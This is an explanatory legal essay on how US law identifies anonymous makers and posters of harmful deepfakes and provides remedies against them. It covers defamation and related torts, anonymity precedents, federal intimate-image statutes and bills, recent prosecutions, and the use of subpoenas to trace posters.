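# Legal mechanisms for attributing and remedying harm from anonymous synthetic media

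## What synthetic media changes and what the law already provides

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Many people make synthetic media without harming anyone, but when someone publishes a damaging deepfake anonymously, the person it shows may have a valid legal claim and not know whom to sue.

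Most of the legal tools for addressing harm from anonymous synthetic media are older than the technology. Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputations. Courts allow suits against unidentified defendants and can order companies to hand over identifying records. Newer statutes put duties on the websites that host fakes and on some of the companies whose software makes them. In the United States, these tools can conflict with the constitutional right to speak anonymously. American courts have worked through that conflict in more detail than courts elsewhere, so most of the relevant cases are American.

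### The maker and the apparent speaker

A recording used to be decent evidence of who had spoken, because few people had the skill and equipment to forge one convincingly. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), found that many generators are now free or cheap, need no technical expertise and can be used anonymously. It cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time, though fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to detect. The face and voice in a clip are now much weaker evidence of where it came from. Unlike readers of an unsigned letter, viewers fooled by a deepfake don't realize that its source is unknown, and they blame the victim it impersonates.

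The person who makes a fake and the person who passes it off as genuine can also be different people. In October 2026 a video circulated that appeared to show the philanthropist Susan Dell dancing at a patio party. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that it had appeared on Instagram on October 16 with AI disclaimers. The false claim came twelve days later, when an account on X posted the video with the words "OMG, this isn't AI." Another Lead Stories *Fact Check* (2026) that month covered a fake clip of a man who claimed to be a former student of James Talarico, a Democratic nominee for the US Senate. A real man, Zyon Lewis, said that the person on screen was not him. Such a clip can wrong both the politician under discussion and the apparent speaker.

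It is hard to say how often any of this happens, and the best figures cover only sexual images. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reported on a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, led by RMIT University in Melbourne. Seven percent reported that, since they turned 18, someone had used AI to make or alter intimate images of them, shared AI-generated ones, or threatened to. Almost 87% of this group reported some effect on their health, relationships, work or finances. An earlier survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues cite, put the share at 2.2%, but that figure covers only the making of images. The RMIT figure also includes threats, so the difference doesn't establish a rise.

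The surveys and the public record also differ on who the victims are. Men in the RMIT survey reported the abuse at more than twice the rate of women, 10.2% against 3.8%, although women reported worse effects. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, audited the material itself. Among 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union, the audit linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography, or about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred. Politicians are an unusual group, and an audit of this kind misses threats and images that circulate privately, which may explain part of the gap. Shultz also found that exposure was no lower in countries with statutes aimed at deepfakes, and attributes this to weak enforcement.

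There is no comparable count of non-sexual fakes, such as forged speeches. Most of the evidence, according to Bengio and colleagues, comes from databases of reported incidents, and victims are often too embarrassed or frightened to report.

### Three questions and one example

A case involving anonymous synthetic media raises three questions: who did it, what wrong they did, and who must remove the fake or pay for the damage. These questions can't always be answered in that order. An American court will usually want to know something about the wrong before it orders anyone to identify the person responsible, and a victim who never learns that person's name may still get the fake taken down.

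In a hypothetical case, an anonymous account on a social media platform posts a video in which a school principal appears to insult her pupils' families. She never said any of it; someone made the video with a commercial AI generator. Three other accounts repost it. Nobody can yet tell whether the person behind the first account made the video, or whether the reposters knew it was fake. The setting is realistic enough. Banerji (2026), in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared*, reported survey data showing that many educators know little about the risk.

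### Defamation

The principal's most obvious claim is defamation. *Defamation*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, describes it as a written statement (libel) or a spoken one (slander) that harms someone's reputation in the community, and adds that it generally involves a false assertion of fact. State law governs the claim, so details vary. Many state courts start from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, under which the plaintiff must prove four things:

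- a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff
- an unprivileged publication of it to someone else
- fault on the publisher's part, amounting at least to negligence
- damage, unless the statement is of a kind that supports a claim without proof of specific loss

The legal standard for a defamatory statement is fairly low. Another casebook chapter, *Defamation*, reprints an opinion in which an Ohio court defined it as any statement that tends to injure a person's reputation or expose them to public hatred, contempt, ridicule, shame or disgrace. A video of a principal insulting families easily meets that definition.

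Falsity is harder to assess because the video contains no sentence to check, but it conveys that this woman said these words. She can prove falsity by showing that the recording is synthetic and that she never said them. The burden is hers, since the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions require even a private plaintiff to prove that the statement is false. A prominent AI label would change the analysis, because viewers who know that a scene is artificial may not take it as a claim about real events. On that reasoning, the X post in the Dell episode is more open to a defamation claim than the Instagram post, if a video of someone dancing could harm her reputation at all.

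"Publication" legally means communication to at least one person other than the plaintiff, so a message to one parent would be enough. "Unprivileged" excludes statements made in settings where the law gives people more freedom to speak, such as testimony in court. An anonymous social media post will rarely be privileged.

The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person generally needs to show only negligence, meaning that the publisher failed to take reasonable care over the truth. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials have had to prove actual malice, and the Court later extended the rule to public figures such as celebrities. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require spite. The higher standard exists because people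 arguing about public affairs will get some facts wrong, and many would keep quiet if they could be held liable for every honest mistake.

A school principal is a borderline case. She holds a public post, and parents legitimately argue about how she does her job, but she has no campaign staff or press office to answer a false story. American courts have disagreed about whether principals count as public officials. The distinction may hardly matter for the video's maker, who knew the scene never happened and so would meet even the higher standard of fault for public officials, unless they meant it as an obvious joke. A reposter who believed the video has a much stronger defense. The principal would struggle to prove what someone knew without knowing who they are.

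### Intermediaries

In legal usage, an intermediary is a service that hosts, carries or indexes what other people post. In the principal's case, the platform hosts the video, an internet provider carries the poster's traffic, and a search engine may index the page. These companies matter to her because they hold the records that could lead to the account holder, and because they can make the video hard to find even if no one knows who posted it.

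Removing content from one place does not necessarily remove it from others. After the seizure of a website that hosted large numbers of deepfakes, Shultz could still find 47 of its records through Google more than a month later.

The platform is also the only party whose name and address the principal has from the start. In the United States, however, a defamation suit against it usually fails because Section 230, a federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. The company behind the AI generator is less clearly an intermediary, because its software produced the video at a user's request rather than just passing along something a user had already made.

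### Why American law protects anonymous speakers

Suppose the principal asks a court to order the platform to identify the account holder. Compelled disclosure like this is called unmasking. The account holder can object under the First Amendment, because two Supreme Court decisions about paper leaflets established that freedom of speech includes the freedom to publish anonymously.

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people responsible for it. Talley was fined $10 for handing out leaflets that gave only an organization's name, post office box and telephone number. They called for a boycott of certain merchants, saying these merchants sold goods from manufacturers who denied equal job opportunities to minorities. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that persecuted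 groups have at times been able to criticize oppression "either anonymously or not at all", and that fear of reprisal could deter entirely peaceful discussion. He noted that even the Federalist Papers, which argued for adopting the Constitution, were published under fictitious names. Justice Tom Clark, one of three dissenters, objected that the Constitution does not mention anonymous speech and that Talley had not shown that signing the leaflets would harm him.

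The second case, *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), started in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a proposed school tax at a public meeting in an Ohio middle school. Some had her name on them, and others had only the words "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". A school official complained, and the state elections commission fined her $100 under a law against unsigned campaign literature. She died during the litigation, and the executor of her estate continued it. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in her favor by seven votes to two.

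Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that freedom of speech protects an author's choice to leave out their name, just as it protects other choices about what to include. Because Ohio's law burdened political speech, the Court applied exacting scrutiny, under which the law could stand only if it was narrowly tailored to an overriding state interest. Ohio argued that the law informed voters and deterred fraud and libel. Stevens thought that a stranger's name on a handbill tells voters little. He took the interest in deterring fraud and libel more seriously, but the law covered every unsigned election leaflet, including McIntyre's, which nobody had accused of being false.

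Neither decision protects anonymous lies as such. In *Talley*, the Court expressly declined to rule on an ordinance aimed only at evils such as fraud, false advertising and libel. In *McIntyre*, Stevens put the state's interest in preventing fraud and libel "on a different footing" from its interest in informing voters, and acknowledged that preventing fraud and libel might justify a narrower identification rule. He also noted that Ohio could already pursue false statements directly, through specific election offenses and ordinary defamation suits. The Court rejected making everyone sign in advance to catch the few who lie. An order to identify a single account, after evidence that a video it posted defamed someone, is a much narrower intrusion, and neither case decided when a court may issue such an order.

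The Ohio election offenses that Stevens quoted in *McIntyre* included a ban on issuing statements under another person's name without authorization. He didn't rule on whether that ban was constitutional, but it fits deepfakes better than it fits McIntyre's leaflets. McIntyre had only left her own name off some of them, whereas the maker of the video attached the principal's face and voice to words she never said.

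Defamatory speech therefore loses its protection, within the limits that *Sullivan* sets. But when the principal asks for the account holder's name, no court has yet found that the video defamed her, and it is hard to try that question without a defendant. If an accusation were enough, a company or politician could unmask any critic by alleging libel. If courts required full proof, the principal might never be able to provide it, because the account holder has much of the evidence about what they knew. American courts generally require some showing before they order disclosure, but they disagree about how much.

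## Legal claims against the person who made or posted a fake

A defamation claim fits the principal's video because the video makes her appear to say something that damages her reputation. Other fakes cause different harms. A cloned voice may advertise a product its owner never endorsed, or a fabricated nude may circulate under a caption admitting that it is fake. Plaintiffs therefore tend to plead several claims at once. Each claim requires different evidence, which matters especially when a plaintiff must support her claim before a court will unmask the poster.

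### Defamation and false light

The traditional rule treats a person who repeats a libel as a publisher of it, so in theory the principal could sue the accounts that reposted the video as well as the one that first posted it. But Section 230 protects any "user" of an online service as well as its provider, and in *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006) the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who had posted someone else's article to internet newsgroups. On that reading, someone who merely reposts the video may avoid a defamation claim even if they knew it was fake. The protection covers only content supplied by someone else, so it would not cover the false caption that an X user wrote presenting the Susan Dell video as genuine.

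False light is a related claim for people whom a publication misrepresents, even if it doesn't damage their reputation. Under the Restatement, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant gave publicity to something that placed her before the public in a false light, that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive, and that the defendant knew of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it. A fake video of a private citizen endorsing a cause she detests could qualify, though many viewers would think no worse of her. As early as 1816, an English court stopped a publisher from selling poems under Lord Byron's name that Byron had not written.

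False light is narrower than defamation in two respects. It requires publicity, meaning communication to the public at large or to enough people that the matter will probably become public, so sending a fake to one parent would not qualify. The Restatement also requires knowledge or recklessness, even when the plaintiff is a private person, so a merely careless reposter would not be liable. Several states, including New York, Texas and Florida, do not recognize false light, partly because their courts thought it duplicated defamation.

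### Appropriation of likeness

Someone who uses another person's name or likeness for their own benefit commits appropriation. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that anyone was fooled, so a disclaimer is not a defense in itself. The closely related right of publicity protects the commercial value of a person's identity, and it can cover their voice. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), a federal appeals court let the singer Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which a hired singer imitated her. A voice clone can produce the same kind of imitation without a hired singer. In a 2025 law paper, Goodyear compares deepfakes to the earlier image-making technology that led courts to give people control over their likenesses.

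An advertiser that posts a fake is a natural defendant. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* reported on a suit by a content creator who had agreed to be a brand ambassador for the underwear company EBY. She alleges that the company used AI to make a version of her and posted a video showing that version partially nude. If she proves this, the outcome will probably depend on the scope of her agreement, since she had consented to some promotional use of her image.

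The principal would have more trouble, because whoever posted her video seems to have wanted to embarrass her and earned nothing from it. The Restatement's version does not require a commercial motive, but many states do. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade. The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right over digital replicas, but Congress has not enacted it.

### Intentional infliction of emotional distress

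This claim requires extreme and outrageous conduct, intent to cause severe emotional distress or reckless disregard of that risk, and proof that severe distress resulted. Courts set a high threshold, which insults and ordinary cruelty do not meet. A fabricated sexual video sent to the victim's parents and employer probably would meet it. The principal's video is a closer case, and a court might consider whether the maker also encouraged people to threaten her.

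A plaintiff suing for intentional infliction of emotional distress does not have to prove falsity, which makes the claim attractive to someone whose defamation case would fail because the fake was labeled as fake. Public figures lost this option in 1988, when the Supreme Court held in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* that they must also prove a false statement of fact made with actual malice.

### Parody and labels

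*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* concerned a mock liqueur advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. Small print at the bottom of the page labeled it a parody. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the page as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that a public figure or official cannot recover for emotional distress caused by a publication without showing that it contained a false statement of fact made with actual malice. The Court reasoned that juries could otherwise punish political cartoonists for being offensive.

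The Falwell parody was so absurd that its small print hardly mattered. A realistic video lacks that signal, so its maker depends much more on the wording and placement of any AI label, or on a scenario too ridiculous to believe. A label that viewers see only when they open the description may do little. Labels can also disappear when someone reposts a video, as happened in the Dell episode.

*Falwell* leaves more room for private plaintiffs. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Court later protected speech on matters of public concern even when it hurts private people, setting aside a verdict of several million dollars against a church that had picketed a soldier's funeral. But the church's signs expressed opinions. A private person whom a deepfake shows in an invented sex scene can argue that the video addresses no public question. Labeling the video as fake is a weak defense in such a case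 because people can find the images humiliating without believing them.

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors. Four justices rejected the idea that speech loses protection merely because it is false. Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and noted that impersonation laws typically require more than a lie, such as proof that someone was deceived into acting on it. Legislatures can therefore punish fakes that defraud, defame or otherwise injure people, but a ban on all deepfakes would face serious constitutional problems.

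### State impersonation and deepfake statutes

Many states have made online impersonation an offense, and some let the victim sue. California's statute applies to anyone who knowingly and credibly impersonates a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. An impersonation is credible if someone would reasonably believe that the defendant was the person impersonated. This test fits deepfakes imperfectly. Someone who posts a fake video of a school principal from an account with her name and picture is plainly posing as her, but someone who posts it from an account called "School Watch" can argue that they never claimed to be her. Legislators writing before generative AI had little reason to decide whether a fake video is itself an impersonation when the account that posts it doesn't pose as the person shown.

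Newer statutes deal with synthetic media directly, and most address sexual images. California allows the person shown to sue over sexual material made by "digitization". A draft amendment from the California Legislature (2025) defined the term to include realistically presenting another person's nude body, or a computer-generated one, as the victim's. Such wording addresses the obvious defense to a face swap, that the body on screen belongs to someone else.

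Election statutes have fared worse, largely for the reasons given in *Alvarez*. Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reports that in October 2024 a federal judge blocked California's AB 2839, which allowed private lawsuits over election deepfakes, calling it a "blunt tool" that risked suppressing protected expression. According to the legal information site FindLaw, Minnesota's election law exposes people who spread deepfakes, but not platforms, to criminal charges. X Corp. challenged the law anyway, and the judge disagreed with the company's argument that the law would injure it. A candidate may therefore have a weaker statutory claim over a forged speech than a private citizen has over a forged nude, although both can still sue for defamation.

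### The federal claim for disclosure of intimate images

Since October 2022 federal law has given victims of nonconsensual intimate imagery a civil claim of their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022) called it the first federal law aimed at the unauthorized spread of private intimate images. The text is in the U.S. Code under the heading *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, at 15 U.S.C. 6851. A plaintiff must prove that

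- the image is an "intimate visual depiction", which broadly means nudity or sexual conduct
- she is identifiable in it, whether from her face, a birthmark or the information displayed with it
- the defendant disclosed it, using or affecting interstate commerce, which posting online normally does
- she did not consent to the disclosure, and the defendant knew this or recklessly disregarded it

Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to one person, does not count as agreeing to its distribution. Exceptions cover most commercial pornography, good-faith disclosures to police, courts and doctors, and matters of public concern.

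A successful plaintiff can recover legal costs and either her actual losses or $150,000 in liquidated damages, a fixed sum that requires no proof of loss. She must prove who disclosed the image. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the parties agreed that the plaintiff was a depicted individual and that the video was intimate. The defendant denied disclosing it to anyone, so the court had to decide that question of fact. If an anonymous account posted the image, the plaintiff needs evidence linking a person to the account before a court can reach that question.

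The section does not mention synthetic images, and its definitions fit them badly. It covers nudity "of an identifiable individual", but the nude body in a face swap is someone else's or no real person's. A victim could answer that her face is part of her body and that everyone recognizes her. That argument is reasonable, but she would have to litigate it at her own expense, when a statute could settle the question.

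### The DEFIANCE Act

The U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which the Senate passed on January 13, 2026, would add "intimate digital forgeries" to section 6851. The definition covers a false intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole could not distinguish from an authentic one, so a crude collage would fall outside it. The bill expressly includes forgeries whose caption or context reveals that they are fake because, according to its findings, labels do not mitigate the harm.

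The bill also widens the range of possible defendants. The existing section reaches only people who disclose an image. Under the bill, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly did any of these things without her consent:

- produced a forgery, or possessed one, with intent to disclose it
- disclosed it
- solicited and received it
- produced it without any plan to share it, if they knew or recklessly disregarded that it had harmed her or was reasonably likely to

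In every case the defendant must have known, or recklessly disregarded, that the person depicted had not consented. A customer who commissions a fake from an anonymous maker would therefore be liable too, which could help when the customer is easier to find than the maker.

Liquidated damages would stay at $150,000, or rise to $250,000 if the conduct was connected with actual or attempted sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The victim could instead claim her actual losses plus the defendant's profits. She would need to prove only the defendant's gross revenue, and the defendant would have to prove any deductions. Courts could also award punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the images.

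Under the bill, a victim would have ten years to sue, counted from the day she reasonably discovers the violation or from her eighteenth birthday, whichever is later. By comparison, defamation claims commonly expire after one to three years. Time spent looking for the perpetrator would count toward the ten years, but that still allows for a long search. The bill's findings acknowledge that victims may be unable to work out who created an image, but the bill provides no new way to find out.

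On November 17, 2026, CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported that the DEFIANCE Act had stalled in the House, ten months after Hilton first made the same appeal. She said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks what members of Congress have said about the bill, still recorded no House vote on December 2. It listed nobody as opposed and 525 of 533 serving members as not on record. The main criticism it reported came from Senator Cynthia Lummis, who said of an earlier version in 2024 that platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes could face a flood of lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, says the bill targets people who make and spread deepfakes and leaves platforms alone. The bill's knowledge requirement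 supports that reading, but a platform that has received a complaint may meet the requirement. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

### Criminal prosecution

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or forged, without consent. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if the material is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intended or caused harm. The penalty is up to two years in prison, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Section 230 does not block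 federal criminal prosecutions, so a reposter who might use it to defeat a defamation claim cannot use it against a charge under the Act.

James Strahler II, an Ohio man, was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, according to IBTimes UK's *Ohio Man Created AI Porn of Women With Their Fathers* (2026). His guilty plea in April 2026 also covered cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse, WHIO reported in *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026). *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reported in September that he had received 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated images and threats of violence against numerous victims. Most of that sentence probably reflects the other offenses, since the Act's maximum is two years. A New York case may test the Act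 more directly. Prosecutors there unsealed a complaint in May 2026 against a 20-year-old Texan who, FindLaw reports, allegedly used AI to turn non-sexual photos into explicit images and posted them online.

Prosecutors can also act against a website without first convicting its operator. In June 2026 the U.S. government seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of deepfake pornographic images and videos, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. It used forfeiture, which allows the government to take property used to commit a crime, in this case the domain names. TechSpot reported that Italian police had alerted the Americans and shared evidence with France, where police arrested a 47-year-old man in Nice on June 10 and accused him of being an administrator. French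 investigators counted about 14,000 people in the images. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* also describes a joint operation by the three countries.

Ordinary fraud law covers non-sexual fakes if their makers use them to get money. A Florida man used AI to mimic a popular streamer's voice and defrauded investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of Justice announced his sentence in November 2026 (*Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026). The principal's video shows nothing sexual and wasn't used to get money, so neither law helps her.

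### Plaintiffs who sue under pseudonyms

A victim who sues normally puts her name on a public court file that also describes the images. Courts can let her use a pseudonym, an option Section 6851 mentions. The DEFIANCE Act would add provisions for sealed filings and court custody of the images.

The leading recent ruling on whether plaintiffs can remain anonymous came in a suit over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In May 2026 xAI asked the court to require real names, according to the docket in Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al* (2026), but on July 30 the court let all four plaintiffs remain pseudonymous. According to internetcases' *Nudified deepfake victims in suit against xAI can remain anonymous*, the court found that the plaintiffs had reasonable grounds to fear retaliation, since public critics of Grok's deepfakes had commonly faced harassment campaigns and anyone who learned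 the plaintiffs' names could use the same technology to make more images of them. Publicity would also lead strangers to the existing images. xAI had argued that pseudonyms would raise its costs and complicate witness interviews. The court answered that the pseudonyms applied only to public filings, so xAI could still learn who the plaintiffs were, and left open whether to require full names at trial. The judge later refused to overturn the pseudonym order, KQED reported.

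### Damages

In an ordinary tort case, the plaintiff recovers compensation for proven losses, and juries can add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. In defamation cases since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), however, a private plaintiff suing over a matter of public concern who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury. To get punitive damages or damages that the law presumes, she must prove actual malice.

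Few deepfake cases have reached a verdict. In the best known, the rapper Megan Thee Stallion (Megan Pete) sued the online commentator Milagro Cooper, who had directed her followers to a sexual deepfake of Pete that someone else had made. In December 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Cooper liable for defamation, intentional infliction of emotional distress, and promoting an altered sexual depiction in violation of a Florida statute. News reports put the award at $75,000. About $16,000 of that, for defamation, was immediately disputed because Florida requires written notice before a suit against a media defendant. The result suggests that a person who only publicizes a fake can be liable under a suitable statute, though the award was fairly modest for celebrity litigation.

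Larger sums have gone to governments rather than to the people harmed. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sued Anthony Rotondo for posting deepfake pornography of Australian women, and in September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay a civil penalty of A$343,500. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant Steve Kramer $6 million in 2024. He had arranged robocalls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. The fine was for breaking a ban on deceptive caller ID, because the calls displayed someone else's number. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges over the same calls.

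AI companies have also begun to sue. The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026) reported in July that xAI had accused a South Carolina man of breaking its terms of service. That is a contract claim, and any damages would go to xAI.

### Injunctions

Many victims want the fake gone more than they want money. They can ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A court can grant a temporary one before trial if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. In *Jane Doe v. Douglas Constant*, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, the plaintiff applied for a temporary restraining order. The court heard evidence in June 2024, with the defendant representing himself, and then granted a preliminary injunction.

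Defamation plaintiffs have a harder time getting early injunctions because American judges are reluctant to restrain speech before it has been proved false. Section 6851 avoids some of that difficulty by expressly authorizing injunctions against further display or disclosure. Under any law, though, a fake can spread widely before a court acts. Fake sexual images of Taylor Swift drew over 47 million views before X suspended the account that had posted them, according to Aikey's (2026) law review article on the DEFIANCE Act.

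An injunction against the poster does not automatically bind the platform. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a lawyer won a judgment against a former client over Yelp reviews, and the judgment included an order for Yelp to remove them. The California Supreme Court held that Section 230 protected Yelp from that order. If an anonymous poster ignores an injunction, the victim may have to rely on the platform's own rules or on a removal statute.

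### Unnamed defendants and the difficulty of collecting

When a defendant fails to respond to a lawsuit, the court can enter a default judgment. The court treats the plaintiff's factual allegations about liability as admitted, but she normally still has to prove the amount of her losses. This step is much easier if a statute sets a fixed sum for damages.

The defendant must first receive notice of the suit, which is difficult when the plaintiff has no name or address for them. Some courts have allowed plaintiffs to serve papers by email or through messages to an account. Judges are still generally unwilling to enter a final money judgment against "John Doe", because nobody could tell whose wages or bank account it covered. Plaintiffs use the placeholder to start a case and then try to replace it with a real name. The Perez Law Group's *Complaint and Petition for Damages*, apparently from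 an Arizona suit over AI pornography, lists online handles for some defendants and describes "John Doe 3" by what is believed to be his first name and by his alleged work on an image-generation service. Axios' *Women's deepfake lawsuit targets AI porn industry* (2026) reported on that suit, in which three women say that men and companies used their Instagram posts to make the material.

Trademark owners have found a partial way around the problem. Federal courts in Chicago regularly enter default judgments against sellers of counterfeit goods known only by their online shop names, and the plaintiffs collect from balances that marketplaces and payment companies have frozen. A victim might try the same against an anonymous account that sells deepfakes or takes subscriptions. It wouldn't work against an account with no money in it, and the one that posted the principal's video probably had none.

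A plaintiff who identifies the person responsible may still be unable to collect damages. The defendant may be a teenager, have no assets, or live in a country whose courts won't enforce an American judgment. Under American law, bankruptcy generally doesn't erase debts for willful and malicious injury, but a plaintiff with a $150,000 judgment against someone on a low income may spend years collecting small deductions from the defendant's wages. A lawyer may therefore decline the case unless the plaintiff can pay by the hour.

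## How an anonymous poster is traced

The principal starts with an account name and a video. To identify someone she can sue, she has to collect records from the companies that person used, usually one after another, because she learns from each company's records which one to ask next. In American courts, she would use the same procedure that record labels and defamation plaintiffs have relied on since the early years of the web, as there is no special procedure for deepfakes.

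### Suing John Doe

Her first step is a John Doe suit, a lawsuit against a defendant whose name she does not yet know. The complaint identifies the defendant by account name, platform and date of the post. She would probably file in state court, since defamation is a state-law claim and she cannot show where the defendant lives, as a federal court would usually require.

Parties to a lawsuit normally can't demand records until the defendant has received the complaint. A plaintiff suing an anonymous poster therefore asks for early discovery, which is permission to demand records before she has identified and served the defendant. Federal judges grant it for good cause. State rules vary, and a few states, including New York and Texas, have procedures for seeking information before suing.

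Courts can quickly grant permission to subpoena platforms. The singer Ariana Grande sued unknown hackers in California on July 27, 2026, accusing them of stealing unreleased songs and photographs. By August 19 she had permission to subpoena the internet platforms involved, according to *Judge Says Singer Can Seek Third Party Internet Platform Info* (2026). California usually requires 16 court days' notice of such a request, but the judge asked "notice to whom?" and waived it. Grande's case was about theft. Before unmasking someone over a video they posted, a judge would also want evidence that the plaintiff has a real claim, and might tell her to try to alert the account holder first.

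If the platform is based in another state, she must also get her subpoena (a legal order to hand over records) reissued there. Most states have made this routine, but it takes time, and she may not have much.

### Two deadlines

No general American law requires websites to keep login records for a fixed period, so companies delete them on their own schedules. The principal needs records from at least two companies, and she can't ask the second until the first has answered. By then, the second may have erased what she needs.

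Police can require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, and can renew the demand once, while they seek a warrant or court order. A private plaintiff has no such power, but her lawyer can immediately ask the platform to keep everything connected with the account, and can ask the judge to order the platform to do so.

The other deadline is the limitation period for defamation, which can be as short as a year. Suing John Doe within that period does not always meet the deadline, because federal courts have often refused to treat a defendant named late as though the plaintiff had named them at the start. California courts are more willing to do so. Under a one-year limit, a plaintiff who files in month eleven and learns the poster's name in month fourteen could lose a good claim, depending on the court.

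### What the platform can hand over

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal statute, separates the contents of communications from other customer records. A platform may give a private litigant those other records, such as the name on the account, email address, phone number and login history. It may not give her the contents of private messages, even in response to a civil subpoena, unless the sender or recipient consents or another exception applies. A California appeals court enforced that rule in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), when Apple sought emails that might reveal who had leaked its product plans.

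This can deprive the principal of excellent evidence of actual malice, such as a message in which the account holder tells a friend that the video is fake. The Act restricts the platform but not the sender or recipient, so she can demand the message from whichever of them she can find. Police can get it from the platform with a warrant.

A recent copyright case illustrates what a court may allow. FlavaWorks, an adult entertainment company, wanted to identify people behind a file-sharing site. Van der Sar's *Judge Allows Google, Yahoo and Microsoft Subpoenas to Identify Gay-Torrents Users* reports that on October 14, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let FlavaWorks subpoena six companies. For each account, it could request the subscriber's name, mailing address, phone number, any recovery email addresses, and the most recent IP address used to access the account since January 2025. The judge's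 order did not include the billing names or the subpoena to the payment processor Stripe that FlavaWorks had also requested. The companies and account holders could still ask the judge to quash (cancel) the subpoenas.

There is no good public count of how often private litigants make such demands. The best-known transparency reports, including Google's and Meta's, count requests from governments. Companies sometimes resist private demands. In February 2026, Google raised First Amendment concerns about an earlier FlavaWorks subpoena, although FlavaWorks says Google produced subscriber data in that case two months later.

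### From an IP address to a person

Suppose the platform gives the principal an email address, which may be disposable, and the IP address and time of each login. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection. Public registries list the provider that controls it, so she sends that provider a second subpoena asking which customer had the address at the time of each login. If the provider is a cable company, federal law requires a court order and notice to the customer, who can then object.

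She has to give the exact time the IP address was used, because providers reassign addresses. Some providers, especially mobile carriers, put many customers behind one address at once and need a port number to tell them apart. Platforms haven't always supplied port numbers. Discord began including them in its child-exploitation reports only after a Senate inquiry, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

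If all this works, she learns who pays for an internet connection. That person may be the author, or the author's mother, landlord or employer. Defendants usually make this argument, but FlavaWorks made it too, to explain why it preferred email records. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), a federal appeals court held that a film company couldn't sue a man for copyright infringement merely because he was the subscriber. He ran an adult foster care home, where other people could use the connection.

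| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login IP address and time | Someone entered the account through this connection | Which person did so, and whether that login posted the video |
| Internet subscriber's name | Who pays for the connection | Who was using it |
| Recovery phone number or email | Who could regain control of the account | Whether anyone else had the password |
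| Payment record | Whose card or account paid | Whether they paid for someone else |
| AI service's log | Which account generated the file | Who posted it |
| Files and searches on a phone | Which device someone used | Who was holding it, if people shared it |

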